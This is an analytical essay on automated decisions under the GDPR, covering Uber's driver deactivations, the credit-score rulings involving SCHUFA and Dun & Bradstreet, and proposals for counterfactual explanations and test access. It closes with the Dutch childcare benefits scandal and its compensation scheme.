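Uber's complaint that the fine is disproportionate is partly a disagreement about what fines are for. The number of drivers affected, which is not known outside Uber and the regulator, matters a great deal if a fine should reflect the harm done, but less if it should deter a company with a turnover of €44.5 billion from breaking the law. A court will have to weigh these two aims. It had not given a final ruling by 8 October 2026, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* (2026). Uber is also still contesting the fines of 2023 and 2024.

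Uber would have had a better argument if the Commission's proposed contract exception had been law at the time, but it would still have owed blocked drivers a human review afterwards.

### The drivers' own lawsuits

Another group of drivers, who worked in Britain and belonged to the App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU), sued Uber and its competitor Ola in Amsterdam without waiting for a regulator. They mostly asked for information. Some wanted to prove that they were employees by showing how closely software managed their work. Others had lost their accounts over alleged fraud and wanted to know what they were accused of doing.

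*The Ola & Uber judgments* (Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) summarises the district court's March 2021 rulings in three of these cases. The court held that the drivers had not shown that Uber's matching of passengers and drivers affected them significantly enough for Article 22 to apply. It took the same view of several Ola systems, including the one that assigned trips. However, it held that Article 22 did apply when Ola's computers automatically docked drivers' pay for rides they judged invalid, because this interfered with what Ola owed the drivers under the contract. Ola therefore had to disclose the main criteria and their role in the decision, so that drivers could check whether it was correct and lawful. Gellert and colleagues believed this was the first time a European court had recognised such a right to an explanation.

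The drivers whom Uber had removed for fraud lost their case. Uber said that its software only sent a signal and that an "Operational Risk team" made the decision. The drivers did not contest this description, and under Dutch procedure a court treats an uncontested statement as proven. So the court found that the removals weren't solely automated, and the drivers had no right to learn the logic behind them.

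A few weeks earlier, the same court had reached the opposite conclusion about other Uber drivers. A judgment of 24 February 2021, quoted in Zwenneblog (2022), declared that Uber's decisions to end the drivers' contracts and deactivate their accounts were solely automated. The court gave Uber a week to restore the accounts and ordered it to pay €3,536.89 in costs, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021). It was a default judgment, so the court had heard no defence from Uber. The court did not test what the risk team actually did in either case.

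The Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined Uber's deactivation of four drivers' accounts in one of three judgments on 4 April 2023. Uber had told the drivers by message that the reason was fraud and that the decision was final. Only one of the messages described the behaviour that Uber considered fraudulent. Uber said that two members of its risk team had taken the final step in each case, under internal instructions to look at facts beyond the software's signal.

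The court was not satisfied with protocols. Uber had not explained how the employees had influenced the outcome, and the court saw no evidence that anybody had contacted the first, second or fourth driver. The court also had no examples or figures on drivers the Kraków team had spoken to after a temporary block, before deciding whether to make it permanent. According to WageIndicator's case summary, *April 2023*, Uber had failed to show that the manual investigation was much more than "a purely symbolic act". The court held that these three removals were solely automated and breached Article 22.

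The court did not treat the fourth removal, that of the third driver, as fully automated, because Uber had interviewed him before closing his account. The drivers did not dispute that the interview took place, and the court considered it enough to make real human involvement plausible.

These three removals do not fit well with Uber's 2026 statement that it never automated permanent removals. Uber may mean that an employee always took the last step, but a court can still consider such a decision solely automated. The regulator's fine does not resolve this because, in cases of suspected fraud, it covers only temporary blocks.

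The appeal court also went further than the district court on disclosure. The drivers had asked how Uber matched them with passengers and set fares, and how Ola calculated and used their "fraud probability score". The court largely granted these requests, as Metikoš (2023) recounts in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*. Companies must disclose the factors they took into account and the weight of each at an aggregate level, in enough detail for the driver to understand the reasons for the decision. Uber and Ola had argued that this would reveal trade secrets and help fraudsters. The court accepted that they might withhold some details, but not everything.

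Metikoš calls the result a partial victory, because the court limited this right to solely automated decisions. If a human really made the decision, even with heavy help from an algorithm, the driver gets no explanation of the algorithm. Uber's interview with the third driver counted as human involvement, so he lost the right to learn how the software had singled him out. Austria's data protection authority had read the same clause more broadly in 2020.

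In October 2023 the district court found that Uber had failed to comply with the order in the case of two drivers and owed them €584,000 in penalty payments, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to the union ADCU. More than two and a half years after the first judgment, the two drivers still did not have a proper explanation, although they had won their legal case.

### What counts as human involvement

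European regulators agreed in 2018 that human involvement must be more than symbolic and must come from somebody with the authority and competence to change the decision. The Uber judgment makes this test more concrete by requiring the company to show what its employees did, which an organisation chart or a written protocol does not prove. Records of employees investigating and rejecting a signal would be much better evidence.

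In March 2025 the Dutch authority opened a consultation on the same question. Its draft required reviewers to have genuine authority to overrule the algorithm and to use it when warranted, according to PPC Land. The second requirement is stricter. A review team that is allowed to overrule the software may still approve every deactivation if it has only ninety seconds per case, or if a manager questions only its decisions to reinstate drivers.

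How often reviewers overrule the software can't show on its own whether they check cases carefully, because even careful reviewers will find little to correct if the rule is good. The evidence they see also matters. A reviewer who sees only the software's signal and the trip data behind it can check little beyond the arithmetic. The file doesn't include the closed road or the cash machine, and the easiest way to find out about them is to ask the driver.

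That is a good reason to give weight to an interview, as the appeal court did, but it is not a demanding test. The court did not need to establish how long Uber's interview lasted, or whether the interviewer could have changed the result, because nobody disputed Uber's account. A company could stay outside Article 22 at low cost by phoning each driver for three minutes and reading out the allegation.

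The test is the same for public bodies, but the Dutch data protection authority had done less to apply it there. In October 2024 the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) advised on automated decisions by public authorities and explained the core concepts of Article 22. It said it had not investigated the matter itself and so had not established to what extent unlawful practices occurred.

### Whether reviewers correct software

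Requiring a human with real authority helps only if that person notices errors. The experimental evidence on whether people do is mixed, and much of it is discouraging.

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. It did worst in tasks that involved making a decision, the kind at issue here. Combining them helped when people outperformed the AI but hurt when the AI outperformed people, presumably because people could not tell when to trust it. This suggests that a fraud reviewer with worse information than the software will tend to overrule it in the wrong cases.

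Gaudeul and colleagues (2025), at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, studied whether human oversight prevents discrimination by AI. About 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. Some received advice from a system that discriminated and others from one designed to be fair. Participants followed the advice of both systems equally often, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. This isn't surprising, because discrimination is a pattern across many files and a reviewer sees them one at a time.

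The usual explanation for such results is automation bias, but people may defer to advice whether it comes from a machine or a person. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, the last group all civil servants. They compared advice from an algorithm with equivalent advice from a human expert and found no sign that people followed the algorithm more. In the second experiment, participants were more inclined to follow advice from either source when it matched a stereotype about the person concerned. The civil servants did not show this pattern, perhaps because the study took place shortly after a national scandal over discrimination in childcare benefits.

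The most hopeful evidence comes from real work rather than a laboratory. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a statistical model gave child protection staff a risk score for each report of possible abuse or neglect, and for a time a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores staff had seen with the correct ones. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it. They did not know about the fault, but they knew what the caller had reported and could look up the family's records, so they had a basis for disagreeing.

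Uber's risk team, as the court described it, was closer to the laboratory participants, since it had a signal and no contact with the driver. None of these studies tested what happens after someone objects. A reviewer who has read the driver's account has information that the software never had, which is a reason to let people contest a decision as well as having a human review it, though this doesn't help drivers who never object.

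### What the drivers received

The drivers receive nothing from the fine. PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital rights group that helped the French drivers obtain their data, told Reuters that it was preparing a class action for compensation. The two British drivers were owed more than anyone in the French complaint, but they were owed penalty payments because Uber disobeyed a court, not because it had closed their accounts.

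Drivers who had never complained did benefit in one respect, because Uber stopped the practice. The authority dates the conduct only up to 2022, about four years before the fine. By then the Dutch investigation was under way and courts had ruled in the first lawsuits. The timing may be a coincidence, but the investigation or the lawsuits probably played some part. If so, the threat of a sanction helped correct the system years before the fine was imposed.

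Six years is too long for almost any remedy to help a driver who had already lost an account. A driver removed in 2020 had to find other work within weeks and may since have sold the car, so getting the account back in 2026 would help little. Under Dutch law, a claim for damages generally expires five years after the person learns of the damage and who caused it, so a driver who sensibly waited for the regulator's findings may have lost the right to claim.

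The drivers in these cases had considerable help. The Ligue des droits de l'Homme wrote the French drivers' complaint, and PersonalData.io pursued their data. The British drivers had a union willing to fund an appeal and to go back to court when Uber did not comply. A driver acting alone would have faced Uber's lawyers over perhaps a few thousand euros in lost earnings, and would first have had to show that the risk team in Kraków did little, without being able to see how it worked.

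Another collective case began in 2026, when the foundation WIE International sued Uber in the Netherlands on behalf of drivers in seven countries. *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, an extract from its claim, argues that Uber breaches Article 22 by letting software set drivers' pay and allocate trips. Economists commissioned by the foundation estimated that 48% of the drivers in a Dutch dataset had ended up earning less per hour, losing an average of €7,508 a year. The foundation's figures are preliminary, and Uber has yet to answer them in court. The claim is about pay, not blocked accounts, and it covers people who drove at least one trip since 1 December 2020. Unless the court picks an earlier date, it excludes drivers whom the software permanently removed in 2019.

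## Credit scores and the right to an explanation

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer identified in court papers as CK. It relied on an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which had rated her a poor risk. Her case settled for the whole EU how much a company must tell someone about a solely automated decision. The Amsterdam courts had faced the same question in cases involving Uber and Ola.

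CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain how it had used her data. The agency went to court and argued that trade secrecy meant it did not have to tell her more. By then it had sent CK a score and a statement that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found this insufficient, and its ruling became final. CK then asked the City of Vienna, the enforcing authority, to make the agency comply. The city refused because it thought the agency had done enough, although the agency had told her nothing new since the ruling.

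CK challenged the city's refusal in court. The case showed that the agency had sent her a different rating from the one used against her. The score she received showed very good credit, while the profile behind the refusal treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. If the agency had sent her a mediocre score, she would have had no reason to doubt it.

The Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what the agency should disclose. The expert's list included the data used, the formula, the value CK had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different people receive the same value. The formula sounds like a traditional points system rather than machine learning. The expert also wanted the scores that the same formula had produced in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the agency's answer.

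### When a score counts as a decision

CK's claim against the agency depended on whether a company that only supplies a score makes a decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union (2023) had answered this question in a German case. A lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after the credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for her data and for the deletion of entries that she said were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

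The Court treated the score itself as the decision when it plays a determining role in whether someone gets credit. Otherwise, nobody would have owed OQ an explanation, because SCHUFA, which knew how it had calculated the score, would not have decided anything, and the lender would generally not know how the score was calculated. The Court relied on the German court's finding that an insufficient score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

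A bank that reads payslips and sometimes lends to people with low scores can still argue that it does not draw strongly on the score and so falls outside this ruling, and it may be right. A refused applicant does not know how often the bank departs from the score, so she cannot tell whether the ruling covers her.

Two other parts of the judgment matter to people who are unlikely to object. The Court confirmed that Article 22 is a prohibition, so it applies even if nobody invokes it. The Court also held, drawing on recital 71, that a statute authorising automated decisions must itself provide for human review, a chance to give one's view and a way to challenge the decision. Article 22(3) spells out these safeguards only for decisions based on contract or consent. Teresa's city relies on statute, so she has a better argument than the text of Article 22 alone would give her.

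### What an agency has to explain

In February 2025 the Court of Justice held that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. She must be able to understand which of her data the agency used and how they led to the result. An agency must explain its method even if it is complicated. Sending her a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because a layperson could not follow either.

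The Court suggested that, for a score like CK's, it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. Computer scientists call this a counterfactual explanation, and a typical example is "You would have passed if your income had been €200 higher."

The Vienna court had also asked whether the information must allow CK to check that it is true. The Court of Justice answered that CK can check the accuracy of her personal data through the ordinary right to a copy of them. The agency must also give her access to the profile it actually used and explain how it arrived at that profile. If a full answer would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, the agency must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much she may see. Austrian law had generally ruled out access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and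 the Court held that national law may not do this.

An agency can therefore no longer refuse to explain a score just by invoking trade secrecy. But if CK doubts the explanation, an authority or a court has to examine the confidential material for her, so she needs to start proceedings or persuade a regulator to act. That is a lot of effort over a phone contract, so an agency that sends a short, plausible and false explanation runs little risk of a challenge from most people.

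The Court also left open how agencies should describe their "procedure and principles", as Covington lawyers noted in Privacy Laws & Business (2025). Two of them had represented Dun & Bradstreet in the case, but they are right. The Dutch data protection authority drafted guidance on explanations in 2026. A Bulgarian court has asked the Court of Justice about automatically generated phone bills, including whether judges may demand the source code under Article 86 of the AI Act.

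### What the applicants obtained

Regulators began to apply the two judgments to other companies in 2025. In Austria, a consumer applied online to an energy supplier, Unsere Wasserkraft, which confirmed the application and rejected it about a minute later. The supplier had used a score from the credit agency KSV1870. The privacy group noyb supported the consumer's complaint, and in September 2025 the Austrian authority found that no human had taken part in the rejection, according to the German data protection blog datenschutz notizen.

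The authority held that KSV1870 had itself made an unlawful automated decision, because it had no contract with the consumer, no consent and no statute to rely on. KSV1870 may no longer use the complainant's data to calculate scores for automated decisions of this kind without their consent. The authority accepted that the energy supplier's automated check was necessary for a contract, and reprimanded the supplier only for telling applicants too little.

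The ban covers only the complainant's data. It does not require the supplier to sell them electricity, and a supplier that insists on a score may well turn down a customer who has none. The reasoning applies to everyone whom KSV1870 scores in the same way, but other people would need their own complaints or a wider order from the authority.

A financial company in Hamburg used software that rejected credit card applications from people with good credit, and the company did not give them adequate reasons when they asked. The city's data protection authority fined it €492,000 after reducing the amount because the company had cooperated, according to the law firm Clyde & Co's commentary *Lessons from Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information's €492,000* (2025). The fine punished the failure to explain but did not itself give any applicant a card. As in the earlier Berlin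 case, the people who asked for reasons had good credit, so they had grounds to find the refusal odd.

A German order in November 2025 also required SCHUFA to explain a score. Such an order obliges an agency to explain its calculation, but changing the score or getting the loan requires a further step.

People who do not know that an agency has scored them will not ask for an explanation. According to datenschutz notizen, noyb coordinated access requests from 2,440 people to the credit agency CRIF and found that CRIF had passed on more than 28,000 scores, roughly a dozen per person. noyb says people are often unaware that companies use their data in this way.

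### A short credit history

Suppose an applicant named Marek Nowak gets everything the Court requires, promptly and in plain language. He works in a warehouse and wants to borrow €1,000 to repair the car he drives to work. The lender uses a points formula without machine learning. Everyone starts with 55 points, gains 4 for each year of credit history and loses 15 for each past default. The lender approves anyone with at least 60.

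Marek moved to the country three years ago and has always paid his bills, but his file contains a default on a €340 electricity bill that belongs to another man with the same name. His score is 55 + 12 − 15 = 52, and the lender refuses the loan.

The lender truthfully tells Marek that his credit history is too short. To choose the reason, the software compares each applicant with a typical successful one, who has ten years of history and no defaults. Marek's history is seven years shorter, which lowers his score by 28 points. His default lowers it by only 15, so the software gives the short history as the reason.

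Marek asks for more detail, and the lender sends him a counterfactual explanation: with two more years of credit history, he would pass. This is also true, because 55 + 20 − 15 = 60. Marek now understands which data mattered and what would have changed the outcome, and he concludes that he has to wait two years. Without the other man's default, he would have scored 67 points and received the loan.

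The lender could just as truthfully have told the applicant, "Without the default, you would have passed." Which of the two explanations he receives depends on how the lender's programmers set up the search. They may have had a good reason to leave out the default, since many such tools aim to tell people what they can do better next time, and nobody can undo a past default. Leaving it out makes the advice more useful, but it also hides the mistake.

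Marek would spot the error immediately if he saw a copy of the file, which lists "defaults: 1". He can request a copy under Article 15, but the lender has a month to reply, and he has no particular reason to ask because the explanation he received made sense.

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) describes a similar case, in which a bank refuses a mortgage because of a wrong or outdated debt-to-income ratio. An applicant who happens to receive a counterfactual explanation about that ratio can work out that the bank has it wrong, but errors of this kind are fairly random, so nobody can ensure that she gets that explanation. Huang and Grote recommend that the bank confirm its record with the applicant. If Marek's lender showed him the entries before it calculated the score, he could correct them without having to challenge a decision. He would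 still have to read and understand them, but that is much less work than an appeal.

### Evidence that a decision is wrong

The problem with the explanation Marek received is a general one. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue that common explanation methods cannot establish that a particular decision is wrong, even when the applicant reads the explanation intelligently.

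A lender wants to lend to people who will repay, but can only estimate who will from characteristics such as income and credit history. Let x stand for a person's true characteristics and p(x) for the probability that someone with those characteristics repays. The lender chooses a threshold τ, based on how much risk it accepts, and wants to lend whenever p(x) > τ. In practice it has only a model's estimate of the probability, p̂, and a record of the person's characteristics, x̃, which may contain mistakes, so it lends when p̂(x̃) > τ.

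A refusal is therefore wrong by the lender's own standard if p(x) is above the threshold and p̂(x̃) is not. This can happen because the record is wrong, as in Marek's case, or because the model is. Explanation methods describe how p̂ behaves around x̃. They don't check the record, and they can't compare p̂ with p.

Defenders of explanations reply that people can check them against common sense. LIME, for example, approximates a complicated model near one person's data with a simple weighted sum. If it showed that asking for a larger loan improved an applicant's chances, the applicant would rightly be suspicious. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that such a conflict, even if the applicant's intuition is correct, shows only that the model makes a mistake somewhere near the applicant's data. Most models make such mistakes, and the lender can admit this one and still maintain, perhaps correctly,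 that its decision about this applicant was right.

They identify other kinds of evidence that should persuade a lender by its own standards. One is an error in the record whose correction changes the result. A lender that rejects this evidence has to question the model it relies on.

One ground for contesting a refusal applies only to models that learn from data. Suppose a lender trains 100 models that differ only in arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers used in training, and that all of them predict repayment about equally well. If 60 refuse an applicant and 40 accept her, at least 40 are wrong about her, whichever answer is right. Unless the lender has a good reason to prefer the model it deployed, there is at least a 40% chance that its decision was wrong. If the lender refused her, it could reply that most of the models agree with its decision. The disagreement is a strong argument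 for having a person review her case closely, but a weaker one for giving her the loan.

An applicant can also bring facts that the software never considered, which may be what CK needed. The data that the Vienna court's expert mentioned included date of birth, address and sex. All of these may have been correct in her file, in which case a better copy of it would not have helped her. Evidence that she had paid her phone bills for years might have helped, but the formula could not take it into account. Only a person could, which is a reason for the right to express one's point of view in Article 22(3).

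Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR already gives people a right to most of this evidence. They accept that training many models and answering every submission would cost lenders money, but say that a lender unable to support a challenge should perhaps not automate the decision. Their legal argument is plausible, but no court has adopted it. They also say that standard explanations alone are not enough to comply, which is hard to reconcile with the Court's remark that information about different data might be sufficient. The conflict is smaller than it looks, because the Court treated the right to check one's own data as a separate right, and an applicant like Marek has to use both rights.

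### The case for counterfactual explanations

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed counterfactual explanations in 2017 partly because a company can produce them cheaply, without opening up its model or giving away trade secrets, and a layperson can understand them. Huang and Grote cite research showing that, between the ages of about five and twelve, children learn to reason about how the past could have gone differently. An explanation that required statistical training would be of little use to a benefit claimant, however accurate it was.

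A counterfactual can also provide evidence, especially of discrimination. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder who applied for low-skilled service jobs with employers that used personality tests. "With a better test result you would have had an interview" would have been a good start for his case, but he would still have had to show that his illness lowered the result and had no bearing on the work. The statement "had you been white, you would have had an interview" could by itself be grounds to demand a review.

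Freiesleben and colleagues ask what evidence should be enough to overturn a decision, while Huang and Grote ask only for enough to trigger a review. This difference explains much of their apparent disagreement, since an odd counterfactual can justify a review without proving the decision wrong. For solely automated decisions under the contract exception, however, Article 22(3) lets people demand human review without any evidence, so a counterfactual helps there only if it shows the reviewer where to look. Marek's counterfactual would direct the reviewer to the length of his credit history, which was correct.

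Huang and Grote are pessimistic about the usual practice of sending one counterfactual that the company has chosen. The company has an interest in choosing a harmless one. It is also unclear which counterfactuals the company should have to send. A model might reject a Black woman whom it would have approved if she were a white man, but not if she were a white woman or a Black man. Testing race and sex separately would miss this. With ten characteristics that a model should not depend on, there are 1,023 combinations to check even if each has only one alternative value.

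Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* that any challenge depends on an explanation, because people who do not understand a decision can only object to it arbitrarily. This is too strong for Marek, who needs to see one line of his file but not the formula. It is more convincing for a model with hundreds of inputs, because someone who receives forty pages of data with no indication of what mattered is unlikely to find the incorrect entry.

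### Testing the system with changed inputs

Freiesleben and colleagues propose giving applicants "what-if" access, which would let them choose a limited set of alternative data to enter and see what the model predicts. Huang and Grote suggest something similar, with help from a case worker who knows the law and the system.

The copy of his file shows Marek that the default is not his, but the lender could still reply that it would have refused him anyway because of his short history. If he enters "defaults: 0" in the test and gets 67 points, he can rebut that reply. But the test is useful only if he can see the recorded data, since otherwise he would have no reason to change that entry.

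*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) sets out the most detailed proposal for letting people test the system that decided their case. Within 30 days of an adverse decision, an affected person could request access to the same version of the system and submit up to 50 variations. The person could appeal if a change that should not matter turned a refusal into an approval or moved them by more than 15 percentile points, and the organisation would have to justify the difference. In Stewart's example, a 58-year-old job applicant raises her score from 0.42 to 0.71 by changing her graduation year from 1991 to 2011. A copy of her file could not have shown her this, because the graduation year in it was correct.

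Companies object that people would use the tests to game the system or reconstruct the model. Stewart's limit of 50 queries addresses both concerns, though a group of applicants could pool their results. Companies gaming the tests may be a greater danger. A lender could recognise a test query and return a cleaner answer than it gives to real applicants, much as carmakers cheated on emissions tests. Stewart wants regulators to run unannounced checks and punish companies that treat test queries differently from real applications.

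Few people under pressure will think of fifty informative variations to test, or even five. Stewart acknowledges this and proposes a standard set of tests that the organisation would run on request, with a report in plain language and publicly funded help for complicated cases. Requesting the tests would then take about as much effort as ordering a free credit report. But the person must ask within 30 days, and someone who believes the refusal was correct will not. The organisation could instead run the standard tests on every refusal before sending the letter, which would do more for the people least likely to ask.

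Stewart supports his proposal with a survey of 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions, which he coded alone. Among the resolved cases, people who had obtained evidence about the system won 101 of 109, and those without it won 1 of 11. Good explanations made no visible difference, and all four cases with a detailed explanation but no access to evidence failed.

Stewart acknowledges that the strength of the cases could explain both the access and the victories, since lawyers drop cases they cannot prove and judges may be more willing to order disclosure in strong ones. His tables also disagree on whether there were 11 or 13 resolved cases without access. The survey is consistent with the theory that evidence matters more than explanations, but it cannot show that a test interface would have got Marek his loan. Nobody has yet published a trial that gave refused applicants such access.

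### Who pays for a wrong score

Marek bears nearly all of the harm from having the other man's electricity bill in his file. If he finds another lender who charges 35% interest instead of 10%, and repays the €1,000 in one sum after a year, the mistake costs him €250 in extra interest. If nobody lends to him, he cannot repair the car, and he may lose the job. The first lender loses only its profit on a small loan.

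The lender is also unlikely to notice when it wrongly refuses someone. If a borrower does not repay, it finds out within months and can adjust its formula, but it never learns whether a person it refused would have repaid. Its statistics can look excellent while it turns away reliable customers for years. Complaints are one of the few ways the lender could learn of these errors, and applicants with little money or old debts have the least reason to suspect one.

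Someone who is already in debt may also suffer from a score that is too high. If a lender overestimates what she can afford, she gets a loan she cannot repay. The lender loses money too, but she may end up with collection costs, a default on her file and a lower score for years. Hardly anyone asks why they were approved, so a right to an explanation is unlikely to protect her before she takes the loan.

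Rules about unpaid debts can also count against people who do not respond. The German provision at issue in the SCHUFA judgment set out several ways in which an unpaid debt could count towards a score. One applied if the creditor had sent at least two written reminders, the first at least four weeks earlier, the creditor had warned the debtor of the possible effect, and the debtor had not disputed the claim. A person could stop a wrong bill from counting under this rule by disputing it, but someone who was in hospital, had moved or was too afraid to open the letters could not, and the unanswered reminders helped to make the debt count.

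A time limit protects such people better. In a companion case decided on the same day in 2023, the Court held that SCHUFA may not keep information about a person's discharge from remaining debts for longer than the public insolvency register does, which in Germany is six months. SCHUFA had been keeping it for three years. It must now delete the entry after six months, whether or not the person knows that it exists. The Court left it to the German court to weigh the interests involved in storing the entry during those six months. Even if that court allows SCHUFA to store the entry in parallel, people can object and have it erased unless SCHUFA demonstrates overriding legitimate grounds, according to the Society for Computers and Law's report *CJEU rules that two data processing practices by credit information agencies*. During that period, protection again depends on the debtor objecting.

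## Welfare debts in the Netherlands and Australia

In the Dutch and Australian welfare systems, harm lasted for years even though people disputed the decisions, whereas errors in credit scoring can last for years because hardly anyone disputes a score. Dutch parents who objected to demands to repay childcare benefit mostly lost, because the courts accepted the tax authority's reading of the law. Australians who appealed against welfare debts could win, but the agency kept raising the same kind of debt against other people.

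### How a Dutch parent came to owe everything

The Dutch tax authority pays childcare benefit in advance, based on the parent's estimates, and settles the amount afterwards. From 2013 it used a model to choose which applications its staff should check by hand. *Xenophobic Machines* (Amnesty International, 2021) describes the model as a self-learning algorithm. It gave each application a risk score, and an official reviewed the highest-scoring ones without being able to see why they had scored so high.

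The tax authority should have deleted its records of Dutch citizens' second nationality in January 2014, but in May 2018 it still held them for more than 1.4 million people, as NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020) reported. According to Enforcement Tracker, CMS's database of fines, the tax authority used nationality data to assess applications, look for organised fraud and classify people automatically in its risk system. The Dutch data protection authority found that the tax authority did not need the data for any of these purposes.

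A high score led to a check and not directly to a debt, so officials could have argued that a human made each decision. Not every family came to the authority's attention through the model. Investigators also targeted whole childminding agencies they suspected of fraud and stopped the benefits of the parents who used them. The official count of victims does not separate these groups, so it doesn't show how many debts began with a score.

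Most of the damage came from how officials then treated parents. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter to parliament from the minister responsible for compensation, lists five signs of bias against a parent: officials stopped the benefit without looking at the individual case, demanded too many documents, ran a "zero tolerance" investigation, failed to ask for a document they found missing, or refused or cut the benefit over the slightest irregularity.

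Suppose a mother's childcare costs €15,000 a year. She receives €13,000 in benefit and has to pay the other €2,000 herself, but can prove that she paid only €1,500 of it. The Dutch tax authority held that a parent who could not prove the full cost was entitled to nothing, so it would demand the whole €13,000. If it had scaled the benefit to the €14,500 she could account for, it would have asked for about €430. Officials applied this all-or-nothing rule as a matter of law, without using a model. If they found similar gaps in three years of payments, she would owe €39,000, even though her income was low enough for the benefit to cover most of her childcare.

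### Why objecting did not help

A parent in this position had six weeks to object to the tax authority. She could then appeal to a district court and finally to the Council of State, the highest administrative court. These procedures were open to anyone who received a repayment demand, and they are better than what most people get for an automated decision.

However, she did not know about the score. The demand concerned her benefit and paperwork, so she had no reason to suspect that her nationality was part of why she was selected. She could therefore dispute the invoices but not her selection, and a judge who saw only her file could not tell that she had been singled out.

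The tax authority also withheld documents in some cases, and when parents demanded their files in 2019, some received pages that officials had blacked out almost entirely. Without the complete file, a parent couldn't tell which missing receipt had lost her the benefit, and she could hardly prove that nobody had asked her for it.

Files have remained slow to arrive even in the compensation scheme. The Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a set of written government answers to the Dutch lower house, gives an average wait of 91 days in 2025 and 45 days in 2026. Some files run to more than a thousand pages, and staff have to remove other people's data before releasing them. The office handling compensation now prepares a file before it deals with the substance of an objection, so a parent does not need the whole file within the six weeks she has to object, but she still has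 to decide whether to object before she has read it.

The main obstacle for parents who reached the Council of State was its interpretation of the law. For years it held that the legislation did not allow partial entitlement, so a parent who could prove most but not all of her costs was entitled to nothing. On 23 October 2019 it reversed its position, although Parliament had not changed the rule. It held that the tax authority could take account of what a parent had actually paid and had to consider whether full repayment was proportionate. In 2021 the Council acknowledged that it had kept to its strict interpretation for too long.

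The Council of State had the power to change the outcome, and far more time per case than an official with a queue of flagged applications, but it thought the tax authority was right. Its view also affected parents who had not appealed, because before October 2019 an honest lawyer would have told them they were likely to lose.

In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, then a legal adviser at the Dutch tax authority, wrote in an internal memo that the authority had acted wrongly towards a group of parents and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow the advice. Palmen is now the state secretary in charge of the compensation scheme and signed the 2026 letter.

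### Two fines

The Dutch data protection authority fined the minister of finance €2.75 million in December 2021 for the tax authority's use of nationality data. The regulator considered the breach so serious that it set aside its usual cap of €1 million per breach, according to Pinsent Masons' *Dutch tax authority handed record fine for discriminatory data processing*.

On 7 April 2022 the Dutch data protection regulator fined the tax authority a further €3.7 million over a list of suspected fraudsters. The tax authority had no proper legal basis for collecting the information and often got personal details wrong, so it labelled innocent people as fraudsters (WTOP, 2022). An internal investigation had also found that staff had instructions to treat people's nationality and appearance as signs of fraud risk.

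Enforcement Tracker does not list Article 22 among the provisions behind either fine. Both fines rest on more general rules, such as the need for a legal basis, so counts of Article 22 cases omit the affair. The regulator may have chosen these rules because they were easier to apply, since some of the conduct predated the GDPR and an official was involved between the score and the debt.

The regulator established discrimination, which the appeals had never done, and no parent had to prove it. But the government had already resigned over the affair in early 2021, before either fine, and neither fine cancelled anybody's debt. The compensation scheme had cost about €6.9 billion by the end of 2025, roughly a thousand times the two fines together.

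### Compensation in 2026

By 31 December 2025, 69,577 parents had applied for compensation and the government had recognised 43,753 of them as victims, according to the progress report *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2026). A recognised parent receives at least €30,000, and the average award was €40,418. The government has budgeted €11.3 billion for the operation, which also covers debt relief, further damages and support for families.

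The state may have wronged far fewer people than it has recognised as victims. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) summarises an investigation by the newspaper NRC, whose sources said that at least 20,000 of the recognised parents were not victims. The argument is largely about notice. The compensation scheme had treated stopping a benefit without first sending a "stop letter" as a sign of bias, because the parent then had no chance to show that she was not committing fraud. According to the sources, the tax authority's records show that many of these parents did get letters. Government auditors had found no reason to doubt the records.

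Palmen calls NRC's account incorrect and incomplete. She argues that the records show that the authority sent a standard letter, but not whether or how the parent responded, and that a parent may have been a victim on several grounds. She has a point, because a record of a sent letter is weak evidence that a parent who had moved, or who read little Dutch, had a real opportunity to reply. But it is quite good evidence against the claim that the authority sent nothing. Palmen has refused to reassess the cases, which would mean repeating every full review, so the dispute will probably stay unresolved. The official figure also leaves out victims who never applied.

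The scheme has produced unusually good evidence on human review. Staff first ran a quick check on each applicant. In the full review that followed, they had more time, went through the records year by year and asked the parent for her account. Staff recognised 14,805 parents in the full review whom they had not recognised in the quick check. The ministry's totals imply that this was roughly four in ten of those who went on to the full review after a first refusal.

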